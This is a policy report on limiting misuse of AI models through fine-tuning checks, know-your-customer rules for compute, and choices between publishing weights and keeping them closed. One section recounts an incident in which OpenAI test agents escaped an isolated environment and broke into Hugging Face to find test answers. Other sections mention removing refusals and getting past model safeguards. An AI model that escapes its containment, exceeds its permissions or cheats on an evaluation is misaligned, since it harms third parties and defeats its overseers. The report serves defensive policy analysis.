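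Anthropic offers fine-tuning of Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, and Sawers reported that this was still available in May 2026. When fine-tuning became generally available in September 2024, it covered Claude 3 Haiku, a small model. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* includes Anthropic's own terms, which bind customers to Anthropic's usage policy and its list of supported countries and regions.

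Tinker's terms forbid fraud, the promotion of violence and other harmful uses, and they ban customers from hiding their identity. Thinking Machines has "the right (but not the obligation) to monitor" customers' data and activity, by software or by hand, so the terms don't require it to check any particular job. Schulman, who works at Thinking Machines, helped design the auditing agent, but according to the paper, the agent needs more work before a provider could deploy it.

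Thinking Machines Lab's separate *Model Acceptable Use Policy* covers the released weights of its own models and any modified version, wherever someone runs them. The company has no technical way to enforce this policy on a private computer. Its *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service*, which cover free access for researchers through other companies' platforms, forbid users from fine-tuning the models or obtaining the weights.

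| Provider | What customers can train | Published rules and checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older GPT models, for existing customers until January 6, 2027 | Automatic data screening and a 13-category test before use |
| Google | Gemini and some open-weight models | Optional evaluation after training |
| Anthropic, through Amazon | Claude | Anthropic's usage policy and list of supported regions |
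| Tinker | Mostly open-weight models | Use policy, sanctions rules and a right to monitor |

The table compares what the companies publish, which may not match what they do. A company may keep some checks secret so that attackers can't prepare for them, and a published check may work badly.

The value of a check also depends on what a rejected customer can do next. If OpenAI, Google or Anthropic rejects a customer, that customer can't get the weights of the company's closed models elsewhere. But a customer rejected by Tinker can download most of the models it offers and rent chips to train them. Huynh estimates that for a small model, this could even be cheaper than using Tinker. For a model with trillions of parameters, the customer would also have to do the engineering that Tinker handles, so Tinker's checks can make the largest open-weight models considerably harder to misuse.

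## Know-your-customer checks on compute and model access

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks require a business to verify who its customers are. They could make it harder for someone rejected by a training service to rent chips elsewhere, or for someone banned by an AI company to return under another name. Researchers and the US government have proposed such checks for companies that rent out chips, and AI companies use their own versions to decide who can use some of their most capable models.

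### KYC in banking

When a trading company wants to open an account at an American bank, the bank has to establish that the company exists and identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank also assesses each customer's risk and investigates riskier customers more closely. Once the account is open, the bank watches for unusual activity and reports anything suspicious to the US Treasury. This monitoring matters because a criminal can pass the first check and reveal the account's real purpose only by using it.

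Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, use banking regulation as a model for AI and describe where it has failed. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, but US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty. Some customers avoided reports by splitting their money across days or accounts, which is called structuring. Others used shell companies to hide their identities. Complying with rules against financial crime is also expensive, and by one estimate it cost US institutions $40.7 billion in 2022.

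### A scheme for the largest training runs

Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies apply know-your-customer checks to customers who use enough computing to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. The threshold would start at about the number of arithmetic operations it took to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million, so the scheme would at first cover only a handful of models. The government would review the threshold regularly, partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

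A cloud company can apply such a limit without reading its customers' data, because it bills by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. When a customer approached the limit, the company would verify the customer's registration, directors and owners, ask in broad terms what the computing was for, and keep records. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government, such as firms on a US trade blacklist, firms with unclear funding, and anyone who asks for far more computing than the leading models of the day need. Cloud companies would also share information so that a customer couldn't avoid notice by splitting a project among several of them.

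Egan and Heim prefer know-your-customer checks to banning Chinese customers from American clouds. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it. A ban would also push those customers to build their own computing capacity or rent it elsewhere, where the US couldn't monitor their use.

They acknowledge that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. Some cloud companies sell "confidential" computing, designed so that even the company can't see what the customer is doing. The scheme is meant to identify who is building the next frontier model, not to catch cheap misuse, and they accept that it would miss smaller models that could help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They think covering every model would produce too much information to be useful and burden the whole industry.

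### The US proposal of 2024

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making a broader version of KYC compulsory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American cloud companies to check foreign customers' identities and to report large training runs.

The identity checks would have applied to accounts of any size. A company would have collected each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and internet addresses, and used them to determine which customers were foreign. It would then have verified the identities of the foreign customers, including people on free trials and the foreign owners of customer businesses. Each company could choose its own method, with or without documents, as long as it could form "a reasonable belief" about who the customer was. If verification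 failed, the company could refuse the account or monitor it more closely while trying again. It would have kept its records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

American customers would not have needed verification, so a foreign attacker who convincingly posed as an American could have avoided it too. The Commerce Department saw this problem and asked the public whether the information on its list was enough to distinguish foreign customers from American ones.

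The reporting duty would have applied when a foreign customer's job could produce a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Within 15 days, the cloud company would have had to tell the government who the customer was, how many operations the training would take, when it would start and finish, and how the customer protected the finished weights. A wilful violation of the rules could have led to a fine of up to $1 million or 20 years in prison.

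The proposal also covered foreign resellers, which buy cloud capacity and sell it on. Attackers had used resellers because many didn't record who their customers were. Resellers would have needed their own identity checks, and an American company would have had 30 days to stop dealing with a reseller that failed to carry them out.

The Commerce Department estimated that checking a new account would take about 20 minutes of a manager's time and cost $39. It assumed that each company would have 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year, which looks low for a large cloud business. Checks on a million new accounts a year would cost $39 million, unless software did most of the checking.

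### The rules in force in 2026

The proposal does not appear to have taken effect. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the training reports. This did not by itself end the proposed identity checks, which rested mainly on an order Trump had signed in January 2021. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the proposal as not enacted, but the entry is based on a copy from March 2025.

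The Commerce Department's 2026 rules are better evidence. Two of them deal with remote access to chips, and both amend the export regulations rather than the part of the federal code where the 2024 proposal would have put its identity checks and training reports.

The first, published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15, lets officials consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The exporter must describe the buyer's KYC procedures, which must prevent military users, weapons programmes and other barred parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

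The second is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. Companies based in China could not freely buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent them in data centres abroad. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send these chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. Suppliers and data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

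*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the limit as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. One H100 chip rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The Commerce Department is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the limit.

| Scheme | Whose identity or ownership is checked | Minimum scale | Status in December 2026 |
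|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Customers training frontier models | About the computing used for GPT-4 | Researchers' proposal |
| 2024 proposal, identity checks | All foreign cloud customers | None | Apparently never adopted |
| 2024 proposal, training reports | Foreign customers training large models | Left for later | Apparently never adopted |
| January 2026 export rule | Remote users of certain chips sent to China | None for chips under these licences | In force |
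| November 2026 export rule | Companies based in China and other listed places | About 760 H100s | In force |

The two rules in force use KYC to keep computing power from particular countries and their armed forces. Neither covers a fraudster in London or an extremist in Ohio who rents one chip from an American company.

### Why compute limits miss fine-tuning

Training a language model takes about six operations for every parameter and every token of text. Two of them run the model, and the other four work out how to change the weights:

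operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

At six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on a million tokens of examples takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁶, or 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is about 240 million times smaller than the provisional limit of 10²⁶ that the revoked 2023 executive order set for reporting foreign customers' training runs. LoRA reduces the total further because the software can skip part of the calculation for the weights it leaves fixed.

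During training, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that speed, the job needs about 18 minutes on one chip, which costs less than a dollar at early-2026 prices. A 70-billion-parameter model may not fit on one chip, but several chips would finish sooner, so the total cost would be similar.

The next table applies the same arithmetic to larger jobs. The second row is the reward-training run priced earlier at about $18,000, with 320,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each. Its total includes two extra operations per parameter per token for generating the attempts. The total is probably too high because it is calculated as if the model used all its parameters for every token.

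| Job | Operations | How far below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 240 million times |
| Reward training of Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8 trillion parameters) | at most 7 × 10²¹ | at least 14,000 times |
| Any training that $1 million of H100 time can buy | about 5 × 10²³ | about 200 times |
| Training gpt-oss-120b from scratch | about 3 × 10²⁴ | about 33 times |

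Even the well-funded attacker in OpenAI's worst-case study, with a million dollars to spend on altering gpt-oss, would have stayed far below the limit. People who alter models this way don't need to split up their purchases to avoid it. A limit low enough to catch the job in the first row would also catch almost everyone who rents a chip for 20 minutes.

The wording of the 2024 proposal allows one possible solution to this problem. It defines training as any process by which a model learns from data, which includes fine-tuning, and it suggests that the limit might depend on the computing used to pre-train the model. Even a tiny fine-tuning job could then have counted if the model's pre-training had already exceeded the limit. But gpt-oss-120b and the smaller models used in most of the experiments on removing refusals would still have fallen below the 10²⁶ limit.

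The European Union also uses a compute test for modified models, but uses it to help decide whether the modifier counts as a provider under its AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models have duties such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model in the Act's highest risk class.

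A third of gpt-oss-120b's training is about 700,000 hours on H100 chips, which would cost around $2 million, so the million-dollar attacker would also stay under that threshold. The 70-billion-parameter job is nearly 80,000 times smaller than even the smallest fallback figure. High thresholds make sense for a rule about paperwork, since the Commission had no reason to make every business that adapts a chatbot write technical documentation. But they also mean that the rule doesn't identify people who remove refusals, and someone planning a crime would be unlikely to file the documents anyway.

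Measuring how much computing a customer uses therefore can't separate harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning. The identity checks proposed in 2024 would have helped more, because they applied even to a foreign customer who rented a single chip. The cloud company would have known who that customer was, but not what the chip was doing. The checks might also have missed training services such as Tinker, because the proposal covered products on which customers can run software they choose. A Tinker customer's program runs on the customer's own computer and sends a fixed set of commands to the company's chips.

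### Checks on who may use a model

An AI company that hosts its own model can see much more than a cloud company can, because it has records of what customers ask for and what the model does. An identity check can add a name to those records.

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models through its API. Someone from the organisation supplies a government-issued identity document from a supported country, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit makes it harder for an attacker whose account is suspended, for example over suspicious fine-tuning jobs, to return under a new account, which they could otherwise open in minutes.

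Companies also use verification to run trusted access programmes, which offer vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. These programmes are most useful in fields such as cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders make the same requests. The Chinese espionage group posed as a security firm to get help, while a commercial model's safeguards blocked Hugging Face's real investigators. A company can check users' claims about their purpose, whereas a model that sees only text must either believe those claims or ignore them.

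OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity to use OpenAI's models for security work with fewer interruptions, and businesses can request access for a whole team. Researchers who need a more permissive model can apply to an invitation-only tier. Members must still follow OpenAI's rules, which forbid uses such as stealing data or attacking systems without permission.

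Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model only to defenders it had selected, rather than opening applications to anyone with a valid document. The company learns more about each user this way than it would from a passport, and it also decides whose software gets protected first.

These programmes depend heavily on keeping model weights private, as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows. Once Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, anyone could run the model without opening an account or being screened by the company. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits, so the defenders Anthropic had selected had a head start of only about five months over people who could download a comparably skilled model.

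A head start helps if defenders use it to repair software, but it won't help much with flaws in equipment that owners rarely update, such as a water utility's control systems.

### Privacy and exclusion

Identity checks create a store of personal documents that thieves may want and governments may demand to see. The 2024 proposal tried to limit this by leaving out national identity numbers, after comments that checking them would be too burdensome, and by restricting access to employees who needed the records for their work. It also required a redress process for honest customers who failed verification or found that someone else had opened an account in their name. These measures reduce the damage from a leak, but any documents a company collects can still leak.

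Customers may care even more about the privacy of their work. Egan and Heim answer that a cloud company needs to know only how many chips a customer uses, for how long and in what arrangement. But with only that information, the company can't tell a harmful fine-tuning job from a harmless one. To tell them apart, it would have to inspect the data or the finished model, as providers of fine-tuning APIs can, and many businesses would refuse to put trade secrets on such a cloud.

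Checks can also shut out people with good reasons to use a model. An independent researcher may have no employer to vouch for them, and someone from an unsupported country may be unable to complete verification at all. Small groups find and repair many software flaws, so a programme open only to large companies would exclude some of the people who defend against attacks. Egan and Heim avoid this problem by requiring checks only above an amount of computing that only rich organisations reach. But this also exempts criminals who rent no more computing than a small researcher does.

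A company can ask for more evidence from people seeking model access as the risk rises. It might require nothing for ordinary use, an identity document for advanced models, and proof of relevant work for a model that writes exploits. OpenAI's tiers roughly follow this pattern. An applicant without an employer could show relevant work by pointing to security flaws they have reported, though this doesn't help a beginner.

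In 2021, some commenters on the Commerce Department's early plans warned that foreign customers would move to cloud companies outside the US. Egan and Heim think their scheme would work over the long term only if other countries adopted similar rules. Countries adopted similar rules for banks over decades, with the help of an international standards body. The US still doesn't require its own cloud companies to verify their ordinary foreign customers.

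### Resellers, stolen identities and private hardware

Other commenters told the Commerce Department that identity rules would fail because skilled attackers know how to get around them. A criminal can use a stolen document, pay someone else to verify, or set up a shell company. This is plainly true of a spy agency, but less true of someone with a passing interest in fraud and no experience of crime, the sort of person cheap AI agents might newly attract. Buying a convincing false identity could be more work for that person than the training itself.

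Customer records can also help investigators when the customer gave a false identity. The 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to record payment details and internet addresses, and either might link accounts that appear to have different owners. Banks learned to look for such links when customers began splitting their deposits.

Stolen access, which is common at the cheap end of the criminal market, is a harder problem because the account belongs to a real customer who passed every check. Verification can't detect the theft, but monitoring might, for example if someone starts using a dental practice's account to write malware at night from another continent. The provider could then suspend access until the account holder verifies their identity again.

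Resellers can hide the real user in the same way. The 2024 proposal would make American companies responsible for ensuring that their foreign resellers check customers. An AI company could write a similar requirement into its contracts with businesses that resell its model. It would still have to find out whether resellers comply, and they have a reason not to check closely because they earn money from every customer.

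KYC checks do not apply to people who run models on their own hardware. A modified model with a few billion parameters runs on a laptop, and the owner needs no account with any provider. The largest models need far more hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. Holding them in memory takes 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, and running the model takes additional memory. Few individuals own that much equipment, but renting 18 H100s costs only about $45 to $54 an hour.

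Those 18 chips are far below the November rule's limit of about 760. An identity check with no minimum would cover the person renting them, but one that starts at frontier scale would not. If governments want KYC to affect the misuse of large open-weight models, the best threshold is probably between the two, with checks required for anyone who rents enough connected chips to run such a model but not for people who rent one or two. Such a rule would cover many honest businesses, and the threshold would need regular review because developers keep making smaller models more capable.

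### Kinds of misuse that KYC could reach

Identity checks would do most against people who repeatedly misuse hosted models. The Chinese espionage group and the attacker in Mexico both relied on hosted models. Checks could have slowed them in getting new accounts after a ban and given investigators another lead, but might not have kept either out, since people willing to break into computers would probably also lie about who they are. Attackers whose malware sends prompts to a hosted model would also be slower to replace banned accounts.

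Know-your-customer checks are more certain to help trace misuse than to prevent it. When police arrest someone for planning an attack, a verified account lets them ask an AI company for that person's records. Knowing this may deter someone who is only half committed, but it will have less effect on someone who expects to die in the attack or who lives where the police won't act.

Many would-be attackers would pass an identity check under their real names, since someone planning a first crime may have a clean record and a real job. An AI company can keep monitoring what customers do after the check, as banks do, but a cloud company that can't see its customers' work can monitor much less.

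None of these checks can detect someone running or fine-tuning a stripped model on a private computer. A KYC system could at most detect something the person does elsewhere, such as renting chips for one large job or buying laboratory supplies from a company that checks its customers.

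## Publishing weights or keeping them behind an interface

Whether a developer publishes a model's weights or keeps them and sells access through an interface matters a lot, because identity checks and monitoring don't cover models run on private computers. Publishing gives the same files to attackers, defenders, researchers and businesses. Whether this does more harm than good depends partly on what each group could already do.

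### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose judging a release by its marginal risk, the extra risk it creates beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. A model that recites facts about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. The researchers adapted a method from computer security and divided the analysis into six steps.

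Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the "patch gap", the time between Mozilla publishing a repair to the code of its Firefox browser and users receiving it in an update. Working from published repairs, GLM-5.3 built web pages that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited. It succeeded against six recent releases, for about $1,000 each.

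The six steps apply as follows:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would do harm. Here, a criminal with $1,000 and some technical skill wants to steal passwords from some of Firefox's 200 million users.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. The patch gap was already a known weakness, and a skilled person can study a repair by hand.
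3. Describe the existing defences. The update closes the gap when it arrives. Until then, the criminal still has to bring people to the web page, and email filters and browser warnings stop some of them.
4. Work out what open models add. GLM-5.3 replaced much of an expert's work with $1,000 of computing. A criminal could try the same with a hosted model, but in Fasano and colleagues' tests, the techniques that beat GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude, and a provider might notice the attempt.
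5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Mozilla could ship updates sooner or hold back the details of a repair until the update is ready. It could also run the same model on its own repairs to find the most urgent ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Researchers carried out this attack, not criminals. The added risk depends on what the same work would cost a human expert, how quickly users install updates and how many people a criminal could lure to the page.

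On this evidence, GLM-5.3 adds a real risk, because many more people have $1,000 than have the skill to do the work themselves. But the risk lasts only for the days or weeks before an update arrives, and Mozilla can shorten that time.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues ran a similar analysis of tools that find software flaws and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with an open model. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions are now in dispute, so their conclusion is out of date, though their method still works. They did find a considerable marginal risk in 2024 for sexual images of real people, with few plausible defences.

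The answer also depends on what an analyst compares the model with, because small increases can add up over a series of releases, as OpenAI's researchers warned. If each new model raised the success rate of some attack by 4 percentage points, five releases would raise it by 20, but a regulator who compared each model only with the previous one would see increases of just 4 points. Comparing every release with a fixed date avoids this problem, though the regulator has to choose the date.

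Kapoor and colleagues point out that their method can't settle whether to release a model. The method leaves out the benefits of releasing the model and the drawbacks of withholding it, and can't cover harms that nobody has thought of.

### How far open models lag behind

If open models trail closed ones by several months, defenders have that long to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to download. Estimates of the lag range from about two to ten months.

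In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months for hacking. The testers gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and looked for closed models with similar success rates. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a network of about 20 machines, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI gives the second result less weight because it had few such simulations. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep following a long plan.

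The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3's hacking score with those of closed models. For general ability, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached an open model's score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights became public on November 4. By December 3, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

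Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a shorter lag on those whose questions are public.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open models since January, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 2 months at release, 3 months by December 3 |
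| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Much of the difference comes from which abilities each figure measures. A model can be three months behind in general and six months behind in hacking, so Raschka's figure doesn't contradict Barry's. The choice of test also matters, because developers can train for a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident. This may explain why open models look worse on private benchmarks.

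The result also depends on the date of measurement, because an open model's lag is shortest on the day it comes out and grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. Raschka found lags at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 95 days for Kimi K3 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, so a single release can shift the figure by months.

The estimates also show no clear trend. UK AISI measured a six-to-ten-month lag in hacking ability for open-weight models through most of 2025, which had narrowed by July 2026. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* gives a lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

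Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Selected defenders sometimes get a model before the public does, as with Claude Mythos Preview. These defenders can therefore have a longer head start over attackers than a comparison of public models suggests.

### The case for containment

The developer of a closed model can repair its safeguards or withdraw it, but UK AISI says that releasing a dangerous open model creates a persistent and irreversible risk. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to judge both what the model can do today and what people will be able to do with it in two years, using better software.

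Attackers can also use an open model without any provider noticing. Saxe's main worry in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* is that private agents could help criminals with many parts of their work at once. One person could manage a team of agents that break into networks and spread through them. Most of these steps are possible without AI, so analyzing them one at a time could underestimate their combined effect.

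Containment also buys time. Suppose defenders use a restricted model to find a flaw, and every three months half of the computers that still have it receive a repair:

share still vulnerable = 0.5^(months ÷ 3)

After four months, about 40% of the computers would still be vulnerable, and after seven, only 20%. The three extra months would halve the number of possible victims. But if it takes two years to repair half of the machines, as might happen with industrial equipment, 89% would still be vulnerable after four months and 82% after seven. These repair rates are invented, but they show why people who maintain web browsers may value a delay much more than people who maintain water pumps.

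These figures also depend on defenders having access to the model and finding the flaw immediately. A company that withholds a model from most defenders as well as the public gains much less from the delay.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both sides of this dispute cite an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents broke into the company's systems and spread through them over a weekend. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several passwords and keys used by its services. The company found no evidence that they altered the models, datasets or applications it hosts for the public. Its AI-based monitoring flagged the attack.

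The investigators then had to work out what the agents had done from a record of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the record to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because it was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model privately also kept the stolen passwords and keys in the record from leaving the company.

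Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing which model had driven it. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, still unaware of its own involvement. On July 19, an alert led OpenAI staff to investigate unusual activity in the company's research systems. They connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and on July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

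OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. It says that no human directed the agents' dangerous actions, so this was an accident rather than misuse.

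The attack shows that keeping weights private doesn't make a model harmless, since none of the models involved was open. But because its weights were private, OpenAI was able to deactivate and encrypt the research model afterwards and cut off researchers' access to it, which would have been impossible if thousands of people had held copies.

The refusals matter more to defenders. Willison considers the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts people's ability to secure software. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in a statement reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face makes its money from open models, so Delangue has an interest in this conclusion. But the company says in its own report that the episode is not an argument against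 safeguards on hosted models, and it advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. If Hugging Face had been a member before the attack, a hosted model might have done the analysis, but Hugging Face would still have had to send another company a record full of its own passwords and keys during the break-in. An open model avoids this, and it also works for a small organisation that no AI company has vetted.

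### The case for openness

Published weights are useful for research as well as defence. Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works internally, and they need the model to stay the same so that others can repeat their experiments. Companies regularly retire closed models, which can make earlier results impossible to check. Much of what is known about removing refusals comes from open models, and all 21 models in Hossain and colleagues' tests were open. Kapoor and colleagues add that researchers can't answer some questions from the weights alone. To find out where a model's biases come from, for example, they also need the training data, which few developers publish.

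A hospital or bank can also run an open model without sending anyone its records. Open models can be much cheaper too. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. Lower prices also help attackers, who can afford more attempts.

The developer of a closed model decides what its users may ask, much as a social media company decides what its users may post. Kapoor and colleagues make the broader argument that open models spread this power among more people. Open models also let small companies build products without paying for pre-training, which the researchers estimate would have cost about $6 million for the Llama 2 models. A fault in one closed model can affect every product that depends on it, and users who can adapt their own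 models are less exposed.

However, publishing weights does little to reduce the concentration of chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download, but most people have to rent the machines to run it. The developers of the leading open models are themselves large or well-funded companies, and they can stop publishing whenever they choose.

### When other countries publish

If one country's companies hold back their weights while another's publish similar models, attackers can download the second country's models, as Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues. The piece supports a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. By its account, the agencies no longer think powerful hacking abilities can be kept out of the wrong hands, so organisations have to prepare for attack.

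Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a national ban on publishing weights could achieve. On December 3, 2026, the best American open model was Ergo, with a score of 323, well below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337. If the US had forbidden its companies to publish weights, the best model attackers could download would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro. If only China had done so, the lag would have grown from 93 days to 177. This calculation treats the two countries' developers as independent, but they learn from each other's published models, so a ban in either country might slow the other a little.

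The argument that others will publish anyway is weaker for the most advanced models. The defenders who received Claude Mythos Preview had about a five-month head start. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, they would have had none. Whether the argument justifies releasing a model therefore depends on how far that model is ahead of the others.

Attackers need only a model that is good enough, and developers with fewer chips have so far followed the leaders within months. In June 2026, the head of the security company SecurityPal AI told Axios that Chinese developers lacked the most advanced chips and enough data to compete at the frontier (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after that, though they don't show that Chinese developers can take the lead.

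### Staged release

A developer can give a model to a few trusted organisations before it publishes the weights. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios reported that the company tested and strengthened its safeguards during that time, and gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter them for almost any purpose.

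Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview. According to Baptista and Chen, the company argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software should also have advanced defensive tools.

Two weeks is very short, though. If half of the remaining computers receive a fix every three months, as in the invented example above, only about 10% would have received one after two weeks, and the partners first had to find the flaws. The delay also did little for the model's own safeguards, which Fasano and colleagues still got past with simple techniques.

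A longer delay would help more, but the developer would lose customers and prestige, particularly if a competitor published first. A developer could base the delay on test results, publishing an ordinary model at once but holding back one that finds serious new software flaws until the owners of the affected software have repaired them. The delay would still need a limit, because some owners never repair the flaws.

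### Testing the altered model before release

Since users can alter an open model, a developer should test an altered version before publishing the original. None of the 21 models in TamperBench resisted every attack, so a rule requiring refusals to survive tampering would currently block almost every useful open model.

A more practical rule would require the developer, or preferably an outside tester, to measure what the model can do with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the altered model adds little to what people can already download, the developer can publish the original model's weights. If it adds a lot, the developer can keep the original behind an interface or retrain it without the dangerous material.

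Such a test can understate the danger because the testers may put in less effort than a determined attacker, and because its result can become outdated. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 got further in the simulated network attack as it used more tokens, so cheaper chips can make a published model more dangerous without any change to its weights. A careful developer would therefore leave a margin between what the tests find and what it considers acceptable.

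### Duties on hosts

People usually get open models from a website such as Hugging Face, and many never run them on their own machines. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where an open model can run. On a private computer, nobody else sees what the user asks. On a general cloud service, the cloud company rents out chips and may not know which model is running. A company that specialises in running open models for others knows which model it is running, so it could filter requests, monitor customers and close accounts, as the developer of a closed model does.

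Such duties could make up for some of the safeguards that open models lack. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. A company that runs the model for paying customers could add its own filter. Such filters would affect most users of the largest models, but not someone running a small model on a laptop.

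A site that distributes models can take them down, which works best when a model has only one plausible use. Kapoor and colleagues consider it feasible and warranted to crack down on models made to produce sexual images of people without their consent, even though it isn't feasible to stop the spread of the general image models they are built on. The thousands of text models stripped of their safeguards are harder to judge because they also have lawful uses, and removing every model described as "uncensored" would mainly lead publishers to change their descriptions.

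A banned model can reappear on another site, or users can share it directly. Removal still makes the model harder to find, which may put off a casual user, but it will hardly affect someone who already has a copy.

### What the law requires

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main US state laws forbid developers from publishing weights. Under the AI Act, a developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and information about its design and use, doesn't have to prepare the technical documents that others must supply to regulators and business customers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

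This exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers and require them to withdraw or recall a model. For an open model, a recall could only stop the developer and the large hosting sites from distributing more copies.

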